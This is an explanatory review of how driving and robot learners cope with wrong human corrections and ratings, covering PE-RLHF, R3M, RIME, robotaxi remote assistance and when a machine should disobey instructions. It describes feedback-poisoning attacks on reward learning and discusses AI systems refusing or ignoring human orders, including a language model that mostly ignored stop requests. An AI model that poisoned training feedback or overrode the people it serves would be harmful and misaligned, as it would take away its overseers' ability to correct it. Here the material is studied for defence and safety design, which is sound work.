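Each *Q* is the average estimate from several neural networks. Because of the threshold, the software uses the traffic model's action when the estimates for the two actions are almost equal. In one of the paper's examples, a person takes over and steers left around a roadblock. The software accepts the person's steering because the traffic model handles fixed obstacles badly. If the person then drifts towards the edge of the road, the traffic model's action gets the higher estimate and replaces theirs.

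The car's policy learns from the action the software chose. Training raises the value estimate for that action and lowers it for the one the policy proposed. It also penalises the policy for causing a takeover, and the penalty is larger if the proposed action was very different. When nobody takes over, the policy drives by itself.

The networks that compare the two actions also need training. For the first 10,000 steps, either a person drives continuously, providing what the paper describes as high-quality demonstrations, or a previously trained expert policy drives. The method's protection against bad corrections therefore depends on good driving at the start.

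### Does the performance floor hold?

The paper's main theoretical claim is that bad human feedback cannot pull performance below that of the traffic model. Its theorem states that

reward from choosing = the larger of (reward from the human, reward from the traffic model)

where each reward is the expected total over a drive. The right-hand side can't be less than the traffic model's reward, which gives the method its floor.

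The equality is not quite right, because choosing well between the human and the traffic model can beat both if the human is better around obstacles and the model is better at following other cars. This doesn't affect the floor, which needs only "at least as large as". The proof starts with a single decision, where taking the action with the higher reward can't do worse than always taking the traffic model's action. It then extends the argument one decision at a time.

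The proof uses true values, but the software uses estimates, which are likely to be least accurate when a poor driver takes over. The networks learn from good driving, which includes few examples of a car heading off the road at an odd angle. Averaging several networks reduces random error, but they all learn from the same data and may be wrong in the same direction. The estimates also depend on the sensors working.

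Perfect predictions would not be enough either, because the networks learn to predict what happens if a skilled driver continues after the action. Suppose a novice takes over at a junction and tries to pull into a tight gap. A skilled driver would then accelerate away safely, so the networks correctly give pulling in a value of 10 and waiting a value of 5, and the software pulls in. But the novice freezes and the traffic model brakes for the car ahead, so neither accelerates as the skilled driver would have. If the car is hit and receives −10, it has done worse than the traffic model would have by waiting.

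The floor would follow if the networks instead predicted what happens when the traffic model continues after each action. A standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees that the expected total reward never falls if every chosen action has a predicted value at least as high as that of the traffic model's action. But the networks' estimates would have to be very accurate. If each could be wrong by up to 0.25, the threshold of 0.5 would be just enough to avoid accepting a human action worse than the traffic model's. If each could be wrong by up to 1, an accepted action could be 1.5 points worse. With γ at 0.99, repeated losses of that size could add up to 150 points, compared with the 20 points earned for reaching the destination.

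The theorem also covers only the driving during takeovers. If a supervisor reacts a second late, the learning policy drives for that second with no traffic model to replace it. After training, the policy drives without the human or the traffic model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum level of performance.

Finally, the floor applies to reward, not safety. These experiments mainly rewarded distance, speed and arrival, and counted collisions separately. A policy can therefore earn more reward than the traffic model and still have more collisions.

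### What happened with novice drivers

Huang and colleagues tested the method with real people in the MetaDrive simulator. Experienced supervisors had practiced in it for at least 20 hours, and novices for less than one. The roads included roundabouts, junctions, broken-down vehicles and traffic cones, and the test scenes differed from the training scenes. HACO is an earlier method that learns from takeovers without a traffic model. A safety violation is one time step in contact with a vehicle, obstacle, pavement or building.

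| Method | Supervisor | Violations in training | Test success | Test violations per drive | Average test distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model alone | None | – | 31% | 0.49 | 109 m |
| HACO | Novice | 166 | 75% | 1.88 | 150 m |
| HACO | Experienced | 37 | 82% | 1.45 | 174 m |
| PE-RLHF | Novice | 35 | 83% | 0.77 | 176 m |
| PE-RLHF | Experienced | 17 | 85% | 0.47 | 177 m |

Replacing experienced supervisors with novices lowered PE-RLHF's test success by only 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for HACO. This is some of the best evidence in driving research that a learner can withstand natural human error, because the novices made their own mistakes rather than following a script. However, each result averages only three training runs.

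PE-RLHF compares less favourably with the traffic model. With novices, it had 0.77 violations per drive and the traffic model had 0.49, though PE-RLHF travelled further, so the two were about equal per metre. According to the paper's discussion, PE-RLHF had fewer violations than the traffic model with both groups of supervisors, but the results don't support that for novices. The higher success rate is also weaker evidence of a useful floor than it looks, because the traffic model often got stuck behind stationary obstacles. A policy could do at least as well as the traffic model and still fail more than two thirds of its drives.

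With experienced supervisors, PE-RLHF used the human action in about 60 to 70 per cent of interventions throughout training. With novices, the share started at a similar level but fell to almost zero after about 25,000 of the 30,000 training steps. The researchers suggest that the novices became tired or inconsistent. As the policy improved, takeovers may also have happened in harder situations, where novices could help less. In either case, PE-RLHF coped with novices partly by no longer using their actions.

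The traffic model also helped when the guidance was not especially poor. In a single run without it, PE-RLHF succeeded in 73 per cent of test drives, with 1.48 violations per drive. With experienced supervisors, the full method succeeded in 85 per cent, with 0.47 violations per drive. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a second source of reasonable driving, whether or not the software spots human mistakes well.

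### Real robots and simulated cars

The experiments differ in how much of the human error was real.

| Study | Who decided when to take over | Who supplied the actions | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A model, under preset conditions | The model, with a third replaced by random actions | Simulated driving |
| Huang and colleagues | People | People or a traffic model | Simulated driving |
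| Zhang and colleagues | People | Expert policies in simulation, people on real robots | Simulated and real robot arms |
| Zhao and colleagues | People | People | Real robots and one simulated task |
| *ROVE* | People | People | Real humanoid robot |

None of these studies asked people to correct a full-size car on a road. The robot results are a limited substitute for such a test, because a robot handling a spoon or a snack packet can usually wait. ROVE's supervisors could pause the robot while the operator got ready, and the researchers then cut the pause from the recording. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres for every second its supervisor spends getting ready, so the situation may be very different by the time the correction begins.

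Supervisors in a driving simulator are under time pressure but in no danger, so they may wait longer to see whether the car recovers. In a real car, they may brake at the first doubt. Late takeovers could therefore be more common in simulator data and unnecessary ones more common on the road, and a method that handles one kind of mistake well might not handle the other.

### Mistakes that people make every time

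Most of these methods look for corrections that vary or seem to lead to poor results, so a mistake that people make consistently is harder to find. Suppose a supervisor takes over and brakes whenever the lidar detects a few points low on the road, even when they come from spray. Imitation learning copies the braking. BEE gives it extra weight because the supervisor always does the same thing. RLIF penalises driving on, and so does GAINS, since every outcome in its data includes a takeover.

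A car trained with advantage weighting or PE-RLHF could in principle learn that driving on is better, because both methods compare the expected results of different actions. But that comparison requires some experience of driving through spray, and the supervisor stops the car every time, so the car never gets the evidence that would show whether the takeover was necessary. Someone who wanted to sabotage training could exploit this by always intervening in the same situation.

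A simulator can help test whether a takeover was necessary by returning to the moment before it and letting the policy continue. If the car passes safely in many replays, the correction was probably unnecessary. Nobody can replay the scene on a real road. A person who rates a finished drive at least sees how it ended, although the rating can also be wrong.

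## How can a learner withstand wrong human ratings?

Someone who rates driving usually watches two short recordings and picks the better one. This choice doesn't show how much better it was, so the learner has to infer a reward from many choices. Some choices will be wrong because the rater was tired, misunderstood the task, could not see the danger or wanted to do harm. The damage depends on how many recordings people misjudge and which ones.

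### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each recording a total reward *R* and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

If two recordings are equally good, raters pick each one half the time. If one is worth 2 points more than the other, 88 per cent of raters pick it.

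A reward model, usually a neural network, scores each moment of a recording, and *R* is the sum of those scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the policy. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies this approach to driving, with raters choosing which of two drives was more ethically appropriate.

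Now suppose that 20 per cent of labels, chosen at random, are flipped. If A is worth 2 points more, the share of labels favouring A falls from 88 per cent to 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 12, or about 73 per cent. The reward model then infers a difference of only 0.99. A is still ahead, but by half as much. Larger differences shrink even more:

| True difference | Labels favouring A, no flips | Labels favouring A, 20% flipped | Fitted difference |
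|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 1.38 |

No fitted difference can exceed 1.39 points, because random errors make one label in five favour the wrong recording, even when that recording shows a crash. This cap can change what the policy does. In an invented example, a hurried drive that arrives safely is worth 0.5 points more than a careful one, and a hurried drive that crashes is worth 6 points less. If hurrying leads to a crash one time in ten, it is worth 0.15 points less than driving carefully, on average. With the fitted differences, which still put every pair in the right order, hurrying appears to be worth 0.13 points more, so the policy learns to hurry.

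Tests that check only how a reward model ranks options can therefore make it look more robust than it is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model for text scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark after training with 25 per cent random label noise, close to its score without noise. By contrast, *RIME*, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), cites earlier research which found that 10 per cent wrong labels could severely damage learning in simulated robot tasks.

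Comparisons can fail to show how large a danger is, even when every label is right. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found that the Bradley–Terry formula underestimates safety costs that are usually small but occasionally very large. In a simulated task where a robot had to press buttons without hitting obstacles, a policy trained with the formula had an average cost of 51, above the limit of 40. Their method also uses labels that mark each recording as safe or unsafe, and it pushes the estimated cost of unsafe recordings well above the limit. A policy trained this way had an average cost of 37.5.

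If the learner knows the flip rate ε, it can undo the effect of random flips:

true agreement = (observed agreement − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With 73 per cent observed and 20 per cent flipped, this correction gives back 88 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of it for language models. The correction needs more data because dividing by a small number also magnifies chance variation. In this example, the learner needs about five times as many labels to reach the same precision as it would with no flips. At a flip rate of 40 per cent it needs nearly 60 times as many, and at 50 per cent no number of labels is enough.

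### When errors gather in one situation

The correction also assumes that people make mistakes at the same rate in all conditions. Suppose raters compare a car that slows down when it can't see far ahead with one that keeps its speed, and slowing down is worth 2 points more. Four fifths of the recordings are from daytime, when 10 per cent of labels are flipped. The rest are from night-time, when the danger is harder to see and 60 per cent of labels are flipped, so the overall rate is again 20 per cent.

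The reward model scores slowing down 1.42 points higher than keeping speed by day. At night, only 42 per cent of labels favour slowing down, so the reward model scores it 0.31 points lower. The policy therefore learns to slow down by day and keep its speed at night. More labels of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in these scores.

The preference order reverses in any situation where more than half the labels are flipped, however low the overall rate. A reward model that did not distinguish day from night would average the two groups of labels and still score slowing down higher. Distinguishing situations is normally an advantage, but here it lets the reward model learn the raters' mistake.

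### Treating wrong labels as outliers

R3M, a method that Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assumes that most labels are right and a few are badly wrong. It gives each label its own adjustment δ and fits the adjustments together with the reward. For each label, training minimises

−ln [1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected) + δ))] + λ|δ|

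A positive δ treats a surprising label as a rater's mistake, so the reward model doesn't have to change its scores to fit that label. The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, stops the method from treating every label as a mistake.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and someone chose the recording that the reward model scored 2 points lower. In ordinary training, this label would pull on the scores with a strength of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. R3M sets δ to 3.39, which reduces the pull to 0.2. No label can pull harder than λ, however much it conflicts with the others. But if most labels about night driving are wrong, their combined pull still outweighs that of the correct ones.

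Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, using computer-generated labels. The table shows two of the tests. In the first, errors fell mostly on pairs that were nearly equal. In the second, the researchers flipped the labels on the quarter of pairs with the largest true difference. A score of 1 means the policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Robot | Close pairs, ordinary training | Close pairs, R3M | Clearest pairs, ordinary training | Clearest pairs, R3M |
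|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M had the higher average in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot and error that the researchers tried. But both methods failed when the errors were in the pairs where the better option was clearest. In driving, an error like that would be a rater preferring a collision to a clean stop. Raters are unlikely to do this by mistake, but a saboteur would do it on purpose.

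The researchers also applied R3M to a language model, using existing human labels for dialogue and summaries. A second language model, acting as judge, chose the trained model's dialogue over the starting model's 64 per cent of the time when training used R3M and 60 per cent when it did not. For summaries, the figures were 62 and 58 per cent. The labels contain an unknown number of real human mistakes.

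The paper also proves that the learned reward can be about as accurate as with clean labels if wrong labels are rare enough. Their share has to shrink as the dataset grows, so the proof doesn't cover a steady 20 per cent. The proof also sets the penalty so high that every δ is zero, which makes R3M identical to ordinary training. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why R3M did better in the experiments.

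### Filtering suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues developed RIME, which discards or reverses suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so partway through training, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model is more likely to be wrong. RIME keeps labels that fit the model's predictions well enough, reverses any that the model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and discards those in between. The standard for keeping a label is loose at first and becomes stricter.

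The filter depends on the reward model it helps train, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. To give the reward model a better start, RIME first trains it without human labels to predict a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

The researchers tested RIME on six simulated robot tasks, flipping up to 30 per cent of computer-generated labels at random. With 30 per cent flipped, a robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 per cent for PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. On a running task called Cheetah, the two methods did equally well on average. RIME also needed many labels, and its success rate on the button task fell to 39 per cent when it had 10,000 labels instead of 20,000.

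In one test with human raters, five students with no knowledge of robotics compared recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, as it learned to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their 100 labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is encouraging, but it was a single task, and a label that contradicts the reward function isn't always a mistake. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels for a simulated robot hand turning a pen contradicted the programmed reward 55 per cent of the time on one dataset and 60 per cent on another. Raters who guessed would contradict it about half the time, so the higher figure suggests that these raters were consistently looking for something else.

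Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depended on what the recordings showed. In one version, they flipped the labels on the pairs of recordings for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. With 30 per cent of labels wrong on the Cheetah task, RIME scored 473 out of a possible 1,000 when the errors were random and 182 when they were on these uncertain pairs. At 40 per cent, the scores were 309 and 2. A filter that looks for labels that contradict the reward model's predictions has little basis for detecting errors where those predictions are uncertain.

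Errors that followed a pattern did not always lower scores more than random errors. On a walking task with 30 per cent of labels wrong, RIME scored 363 with random errors and 625 when the errors depended on how forcefully the robot moved its joints. The researchers suggest that the patterned errors were easier to recognise because they had something in common. Each score is an average of only five runs, and the results vary widely.

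They also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels. RIME came first in 6 per cent of cases on the Cheetah task, 37 per cent on the walking task and 44 per cent on a four-legged one. A method chosen at random from the four would come first 25 per cent of the time, so RIME kept some advantage on two of the three tasks.

A high error rate can be fairly harmless if the mistakes concern nearly identical behaviour. Li, Kethireddy and Das had a small vision-language model, which interprets images and text, judge pairs of pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong 46 per cent of the time, mostly about pairs that looked alike. The learner still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random.

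Other methods use evidence from outside the reward model. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that pick out reliable labels for one another, and adds a few expert demonstrations. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability during training, and tests this in simple games and a blood glucose simulator. The simplest such scheme weights each vote by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, so one rater who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five who are right 60 per cent of the time. This works if raters make mistakes independently, but not if the supposedly reliable ones all make the same mistakes.

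### An attacker with a limited budget

An attacker can try to make the learner adopt a particular bad policy. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies an attacker who intercepts human comparisons during training. The learner compares each behaviour with a fixed reference. If the behaviour matches the attacker's target policy, the attacker leaves the human's answer unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker replaces it with one that makes the behaviour look worthless.

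They tested this in a toy 11-by-11 grid world where moving right earned an average reward of 0.8 and moving down earned 0.2. Under attack, the learner ended up moving down almost everywhere. The attacker also had to deceive the learner less over time, because the learner was already following the target policy more often.

The defence assumes that the attacker can change at most *C* of the *m* answers about any one behaviour, and that the learner knows *C*. It raises the share of favourable answers slightly:

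adjusted share = share + [*C* / (*C* + *m*)] × (1 − share)

Behaviour with a low share gets the largest increase, so the learner is less likely to abandon a good option that the attacker has made look bad. Yang and colleagues proved that the learner then finds a nearly optimal policy if *m* is large enough. In their test, it chose the best action 97.72 per cent of the time, as often as an ordinary learner did with no attacker.

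This is far from practical. With the paper's settings, *m* is about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour. A computer can simulate that many answers, but a person giving one a second would need about 250,000 years. The attacker could change about 5 million of the answers, fewer than one in a million. An ordinary learner would probably have withstood so weak an attack too, but the researchers did not test one, so the experiment doesn't show that the defence made a difference.

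Having several people label each pair of recordings can make a learner harder to mislead. If 100 independent people compare the same two recordings and 88 prefer the safer one, an attacker has to change 39 answers to reverse the majority, compared with just one answer if only one person labels each pair.

### How driving researchers use ratings

For Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E*, trained raters watch a 20-second recording of a rare or difficult situation and find the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software proposes paths from there, and the raters pick three to score. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

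Under these rules, a path whose only fault is a near miss would score 8, and so would a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. A model trained on these scores could therefore learn to treat the two as equally good, even if the rater followed the instructions perfectly.

The scoring is strict about how close a model's plan must be to a rated path. At 11 m/s or more, the limits after three seconds are 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road. The score falls quickly beyond these limits, so a plan 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 earns about 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4, and a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths can score as badly as a wrong turn.

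Other researchers have also trained on these ratings. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language model on 94 hours of recordings to predict human driving. They then used reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes, with Waymo's score as the reward. This raised the score on Waymo's hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, the best result in the company's 2025 competition. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used 120 rated scenes to train software that adjusts how a driving model plans its path, and kept another 358 for testing.

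Poutine has no learned reward model to smooth out mistakes. If someone gives a dangerous path a 9, the policy earns 9 for following it in that scene. The dataset divides its scenes into 11 kinds of situation, so 479 scenes average about 44 per kind, and a few similar mistakes about cyclists could have a noticeable effect. Rowe and colleagues did not test the method with altered ratings, and *WOD-E2E* does not report how often two raters agree.

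Li, Ruan and Geng also tested their method on two simulated highway tasks, a blocked road and a lane change. It kept the average safety cost to 0.07 and 0.08, below the limit of 0.1. However, the method assumes that human feedback contains no errors, and they suggest robustness to mistaken or malicious feedback as future work.

Some driving researchers avoid human ratings altogether. *LaViPlan* (2025) rewards a planner for staying close to a recorded path, and *FocusDrive* (2026) uses a computed score for collisions, comfort, progress and other qualities. A formula avoids errors caused by rater fatigue, but it can repeat the same error every time. *WOD-E2E* points out that such scores can penalise a car for leaving the road even when that is the safest way to avoid an emergency, and that they handle a hazard such as a flock of birds badly because it has no clear outline to track.

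### Mistakes that raters share

RIME and R3M both look for labels that disagree with the rest, so they can mistake a correct label for an error when most raters are wrong in the same way. In the invented case of the car stopped behind a lorry, suppose raters compare a recording in which the car drives through the gap, narrowly missing debris, with one in which it waits. The sun-blinded camera doesn't show the debris, so 99 of 100 raters prefer the car that went. RIME would treat their labels as reliable and might reverse the label of the one rater who noticed something. R3M would limit that rater's influence.

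Raters can also share a mistaken idea of good behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of untrained raters who favour a household robot that finishes quickly but might damage property. In driving, raters might reward a smooth, confident ride and overlook how little room the car left for a pedestrian. Recording the reasons for each choice, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), could help reveal this pattern, but someone would still have to recognise it as a mistake.

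Raters need better information to judge hidden hazards. Waymo's raters can see a map, the marked positions of other road users and what happened later in the recording, but the marks may omit an object that the car's sensors missed. The other road users also react to what the car actually did rather than to the proposed path. A cyclist who braked for the real car will brake at the same moment in the replay, even if the proposed path would have given them no reason to.

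Labels from raters who know what happened next can also bias the reward model. In the earlier example of a few lidar points on the road, carrying on is worth 5 if the road is clear and −100 if the points are a real object, while braking is worth 1. Suppose the points are a real object one time in ten. Raters who know the outcome correctly prefer carrying on in the nine clear cases and braking in the tenth. A reward model that sees only the lidar points learns from these labels that carrying on is 2.2 points better than braking. But carrying on is worth −5.5 on average, so the car should brake.

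## When should a vehicle or robot refuse an instruction?

A vehicle that obeys every instruction will carry out people's mistakes, while one that trusts only its sensors will reject good advice whenever a sensor is wrong. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) about their remote staff. All seven told him their vehicles would ignore dangerous or outdated advice, according to his office.

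### What the companies promise

Zoox made a stronger promise than Waymo. It wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote worker was looking at old pictures. Waymo wrote that its software "can also reject" suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", but did not promise that it would reject every bad suggestion. Neither company explained in its statement how the software recognises bad advice.

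Advice can go out of date because the pictures take time to reach the worker and the answer takes time to return. The companies reported very different delays:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for US staff, 250 for overseas staff |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to worker, 80 back |
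| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. For a stopped car, the worker's response time probably matters more than network delay. Suppose the delay is 250 milliseconds each way and the worker takes three seconds to look and answer. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers 17.5 metres in that time, and only 2.5 metres is due to the network. Even with no network delay, the car has to check that its path is still clear before it acts on the answer.

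Several companies said their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they can't contact a remote worker in time. Markey's staff point out that this assumes the vehicle can pull over safely without help.

The main evidence Markey's office gives against the companies' assurances is the Austin school bus case, in which a Waymo followed a wrong answer. That case disproves any claim that the software always catches bad advice, but it doesn't show how often the software fails. The office relied on the companies' letters and did not test any vehicles. Markey was also already seeking tighter rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he was drafting legislation and had asked NHTSA to investigate.

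Waymo responded to such criticism by saying that its staff help when a car sends a request and do not watch cars in order to step in, according to a letter quoted by The Star. Waymo also told Markey that network quality matters more than the distance to its overseas staff, although its own figures show a longer delay for those staff.

Waymo's account also suggests why rejecting bad advice is difficult. If a worker answers "go" and the car clearly detects a pedestrian ahead, the software has good reason to refuse. But the car requests help when its software is uncertain what to do, so it often has little basis for rejecting the answer.

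### How sure does the car have to be?

This example uses invented numbers to show how a cautious car would handle a doubtful answer. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus and calculates a 90 per cent probability that the bus's stop signals are on. It sends a query to an operator, who is right 98 per cent of the time, both when the signals are on and when they are off. The operator replies that they are off.

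The car can combine the two judgements with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if the signals are on / chance of this answer if they are off)

Before the operator speaks, the odds that the signals are on are 90 to 10, or 9. The operator would say "off" 2 per cent of the time if the signals were on and 98 per cent of the time if they were off. Once the operator says "off", the odds that they are on fall to 9 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.18. That is a probability of about 15.5 per cent, so the operator is much more likely to be right than the car.

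The car should still wait when the probability that the bus's signals are on is 15.5 per cent. If wrongly passing the bus is 1,000 times worse than waiting, the car should go only when that probability is below 0.1 per cent.

With these costs, the car should move after the operator answers "off" only if its earlier estimate of the chance that the signals were on was below about 4.7 per cent. Even if the car's 90 per cent estimate was overconfident and should have been 50 per cent, the operator's answer would still leave a 2 per cent chance that the signals were on, which is 20 times the limit. At 90 per cent, one answer would be enough only if the operator made no more than about one mistake in 9,000 answers.

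More evidence can settle the question. If a second operator independently says "off", the probability falls to about 0.4 per cent, and a third such answer brings it below 0.01 per cent. The car can also keep watching until the bus folds its stop arms and leaves. The calculation assumes that the car and the operators make unrelated mistakes. If they all depend on the same bad camera image, it gives their agreement too much weight.

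The right limit depends on what could go wrong. Suppose a car is deciding whether to creep past what looks like an empty plastic bag, and hitting something would be only five times as bad as waiting. The limit is then 20 per cent, so a car with the same 15.5 per cent doubt should go. Waiting can also do more harm, for example if the car is blocking an ambulance.

The 98 per cent figure describes honest operators. Suppose one answer in 100 comes from an impostor who says "off" whether or not the signals are on. Even if the honest operators never made a mistake, a single "off" could not lower the probability below about 8 per cent. The company would have to verify who is answering and limit what any one answer can make the car do, because better training for operators would not solve this problem.

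### Why "stop" needs less evidence than "go"

The same limit of 0.1 per cent leads to a different response when someone tells a moving car to stop. Suppose the car puts the chance of a hazard ahead at 0.05 per cent, low enough to keep driving, and a passenger shouts "stop". Passengers are nervous, so suppose they are only four times as likely to shout when there is a hazard as when there isn't. The chance of a hazard rises to about 0.2 per cent, which is above the limit, so the car should stop.

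Evidence that weak would do almost nothing to justify going. If an equally unreliable passenger said that the school bus's signals were off, the car's belief that they were on would fall only from 90 to 69 per cent. A car can therefore reasonably accept "stop" from almost anyone, but require a reliable source and a clear path before it accepts "go".

This reasoning assumes that stopping carries little risk, which isn't true on a foggy motorway or a railway crossing. A stop instruction is therefore safer if the car treats it as a request to reach a minimal risk condition and chooses where to do so. Someone who wanted to trap a passenger could also keep telling the car to stop, so the passenger needs a way to get help from someone whose identity the company has checked.

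A car allowed to judge whether stopping is safe can wrongly refuse to stop. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) presents a driving system, Jev-AD, that predicts what will happen over the next two seconds if the car changes lane, speeds up, slows down or carries on. The system describes each outcome in words, such as a collision or a near miss. A fast decision model, Jev, then chooses the safe action that best fits the passenger's request.

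The researchers compared two ways of predicting how other vehicles would move. The simpler method assumed that every other human-driven vehicle would keep its current speed and heading. The other was a model trained on drivers' reactions to the car. When a passenger asked the car to stop in simulated merging traffic, the simpler method predicted a dangerous rear-end conflict in 36 per cent of decisions, because it assumed that the vehicle behind would not brake. The learned model predicted such a conflict in 9 per cent.

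The car stopped in 90 of 100 trials with the simple predictions and in all 100 with the learned model. On a simulated roundabout, it took 8.3 seconds to stop with the simple predictions and 2.2 seconds with the learned ones. The simple method prevented collisions about as well as the learned model, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed that the car stopped less often and more slowly with the simple method.

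The choice of decision model also mattered. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, rarely crashed when given the learned predictions, but it mostly ignored requests to stop. Its average speed after such a request was 20.1 m/s, compared with 4.0 m/s for Jev-AD.

### Obeying people or inferring what they want

The calculations so far treat an instruction as evidence about the road, but it can also be evidence about what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to argue that a machine can serve people better by sometimes disobeying them. Its example is a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

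In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person knows how much each feature of an action matters, but the robot does not. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

chance of ordering an action ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

A small β describes someone who almost always gives the best order, and a very large β describes someone who orders at random. If waiting is worth 2 points more than going and β is 2, the person will order the robot to wait about 73 per cent of the time and to go the other 27 per cent.

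An obedient robot repeats all these mistakes. A robot that infers preferences works out which preferences best explain the whole history of orders, then chooses the action that fits them. After enough orders, it can learn that the person prefers waiting, and it will wait even when the latest order is to go.

Milli and colleagues proved that, if a robot's model of a person is correct, the best robot that infers what the person wants from their orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better whenever the person sometimes gives bad orders, and it always obeys only if the person never gives bad ones. A more error-prone person leaves more room for improvement, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because each order is weaker evidence of it.

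The argument's main weakness is that it assumes the robot's model is correct. In simulations with ten possible actions, the researchers left out of the robot's model some features that mattered to the person. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had obeyed. Suppose a passenger keeps asking a car to avoid a street where children play, but the car's model includes only speed and comfort. The car can't represent the passenger's reason, so it may treat a sensible request as a mistake.

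Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features was much less harmful. The robot became more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than a fully obedient robot and eventually learned the right preferences. This suggests designers should include too many possible reasons for an order rather than too few.

The paper also proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. With the paper's method of inference, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

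Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable. This advice is harder to apply to driving, because their robot always observes the situation correctly and is uncertain only about what the person wants. When a car and a remote operator disagree, they usually want the same thing but differ about what is on the road.

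Faulty sensors can make a car refuse a correct instruction for much the same reason that a missing preference can. Suppose dirt on a lidar's window produces points that look like an object just ahead. The software treats the lidar as clean, so it calculates a 99.9 per cent probability that the object is real. An operator who is right 98 per cent of the time then says the road is clear. This lowers the probability only to 95 per cent, so the car refuses to move.

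If the software assumed that one such reading in five comes from dirt, it would start with an 80 per cent probability that the reading was correct, and the operator's answer would lower that to about 7.5 per cent. This is still too high for normal driving, but it might justify cleaning the sensor, asking another person or creeping forward to get a better view. The software has to account for faults in its own sensors, or it will attribute every disagreement to operator error. An instruction may also be correct because of something the sensors can't detect, such as a vehicle that is hidden from the car but visible to a traffic officer.

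For driving, the advice to err towards obedience is therefore most convincing when the instruction is to stop, slow down or stay back. A car that wrongly refuses to go can usually ask again, but going when it shouldn't may cause irreversible harm.

### Tests of misleading directions

Since at least 2019, researchers have tested how driving models respond to bad instructions, but few have measured how often the models refuse. *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (2019) gave a simulated car directions that the road made impossible, such as "go straight" at a T-junction. The researchers had trained the car to stop if it could not go straight, and to go straight if it could not turn. Versions that used the camera image when interpreting the direction did better than one that did not, as expected, since the words alone do not show that the road ends.

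*LMDrive* (2023) introduced both a driving model that follows written directions and LangAuto, a set of test routes in the CARLA simulator. About 5 per cent of the directions are misleading, such as an order to change to the left lane on a single-lane road. The researchers taught the model to stop acting on misleading directions by labelling each one as "completed" after about a second. In one example, the model was told to turn right from a left-turn-only lane, but it slowed down and planned a safe path instead.

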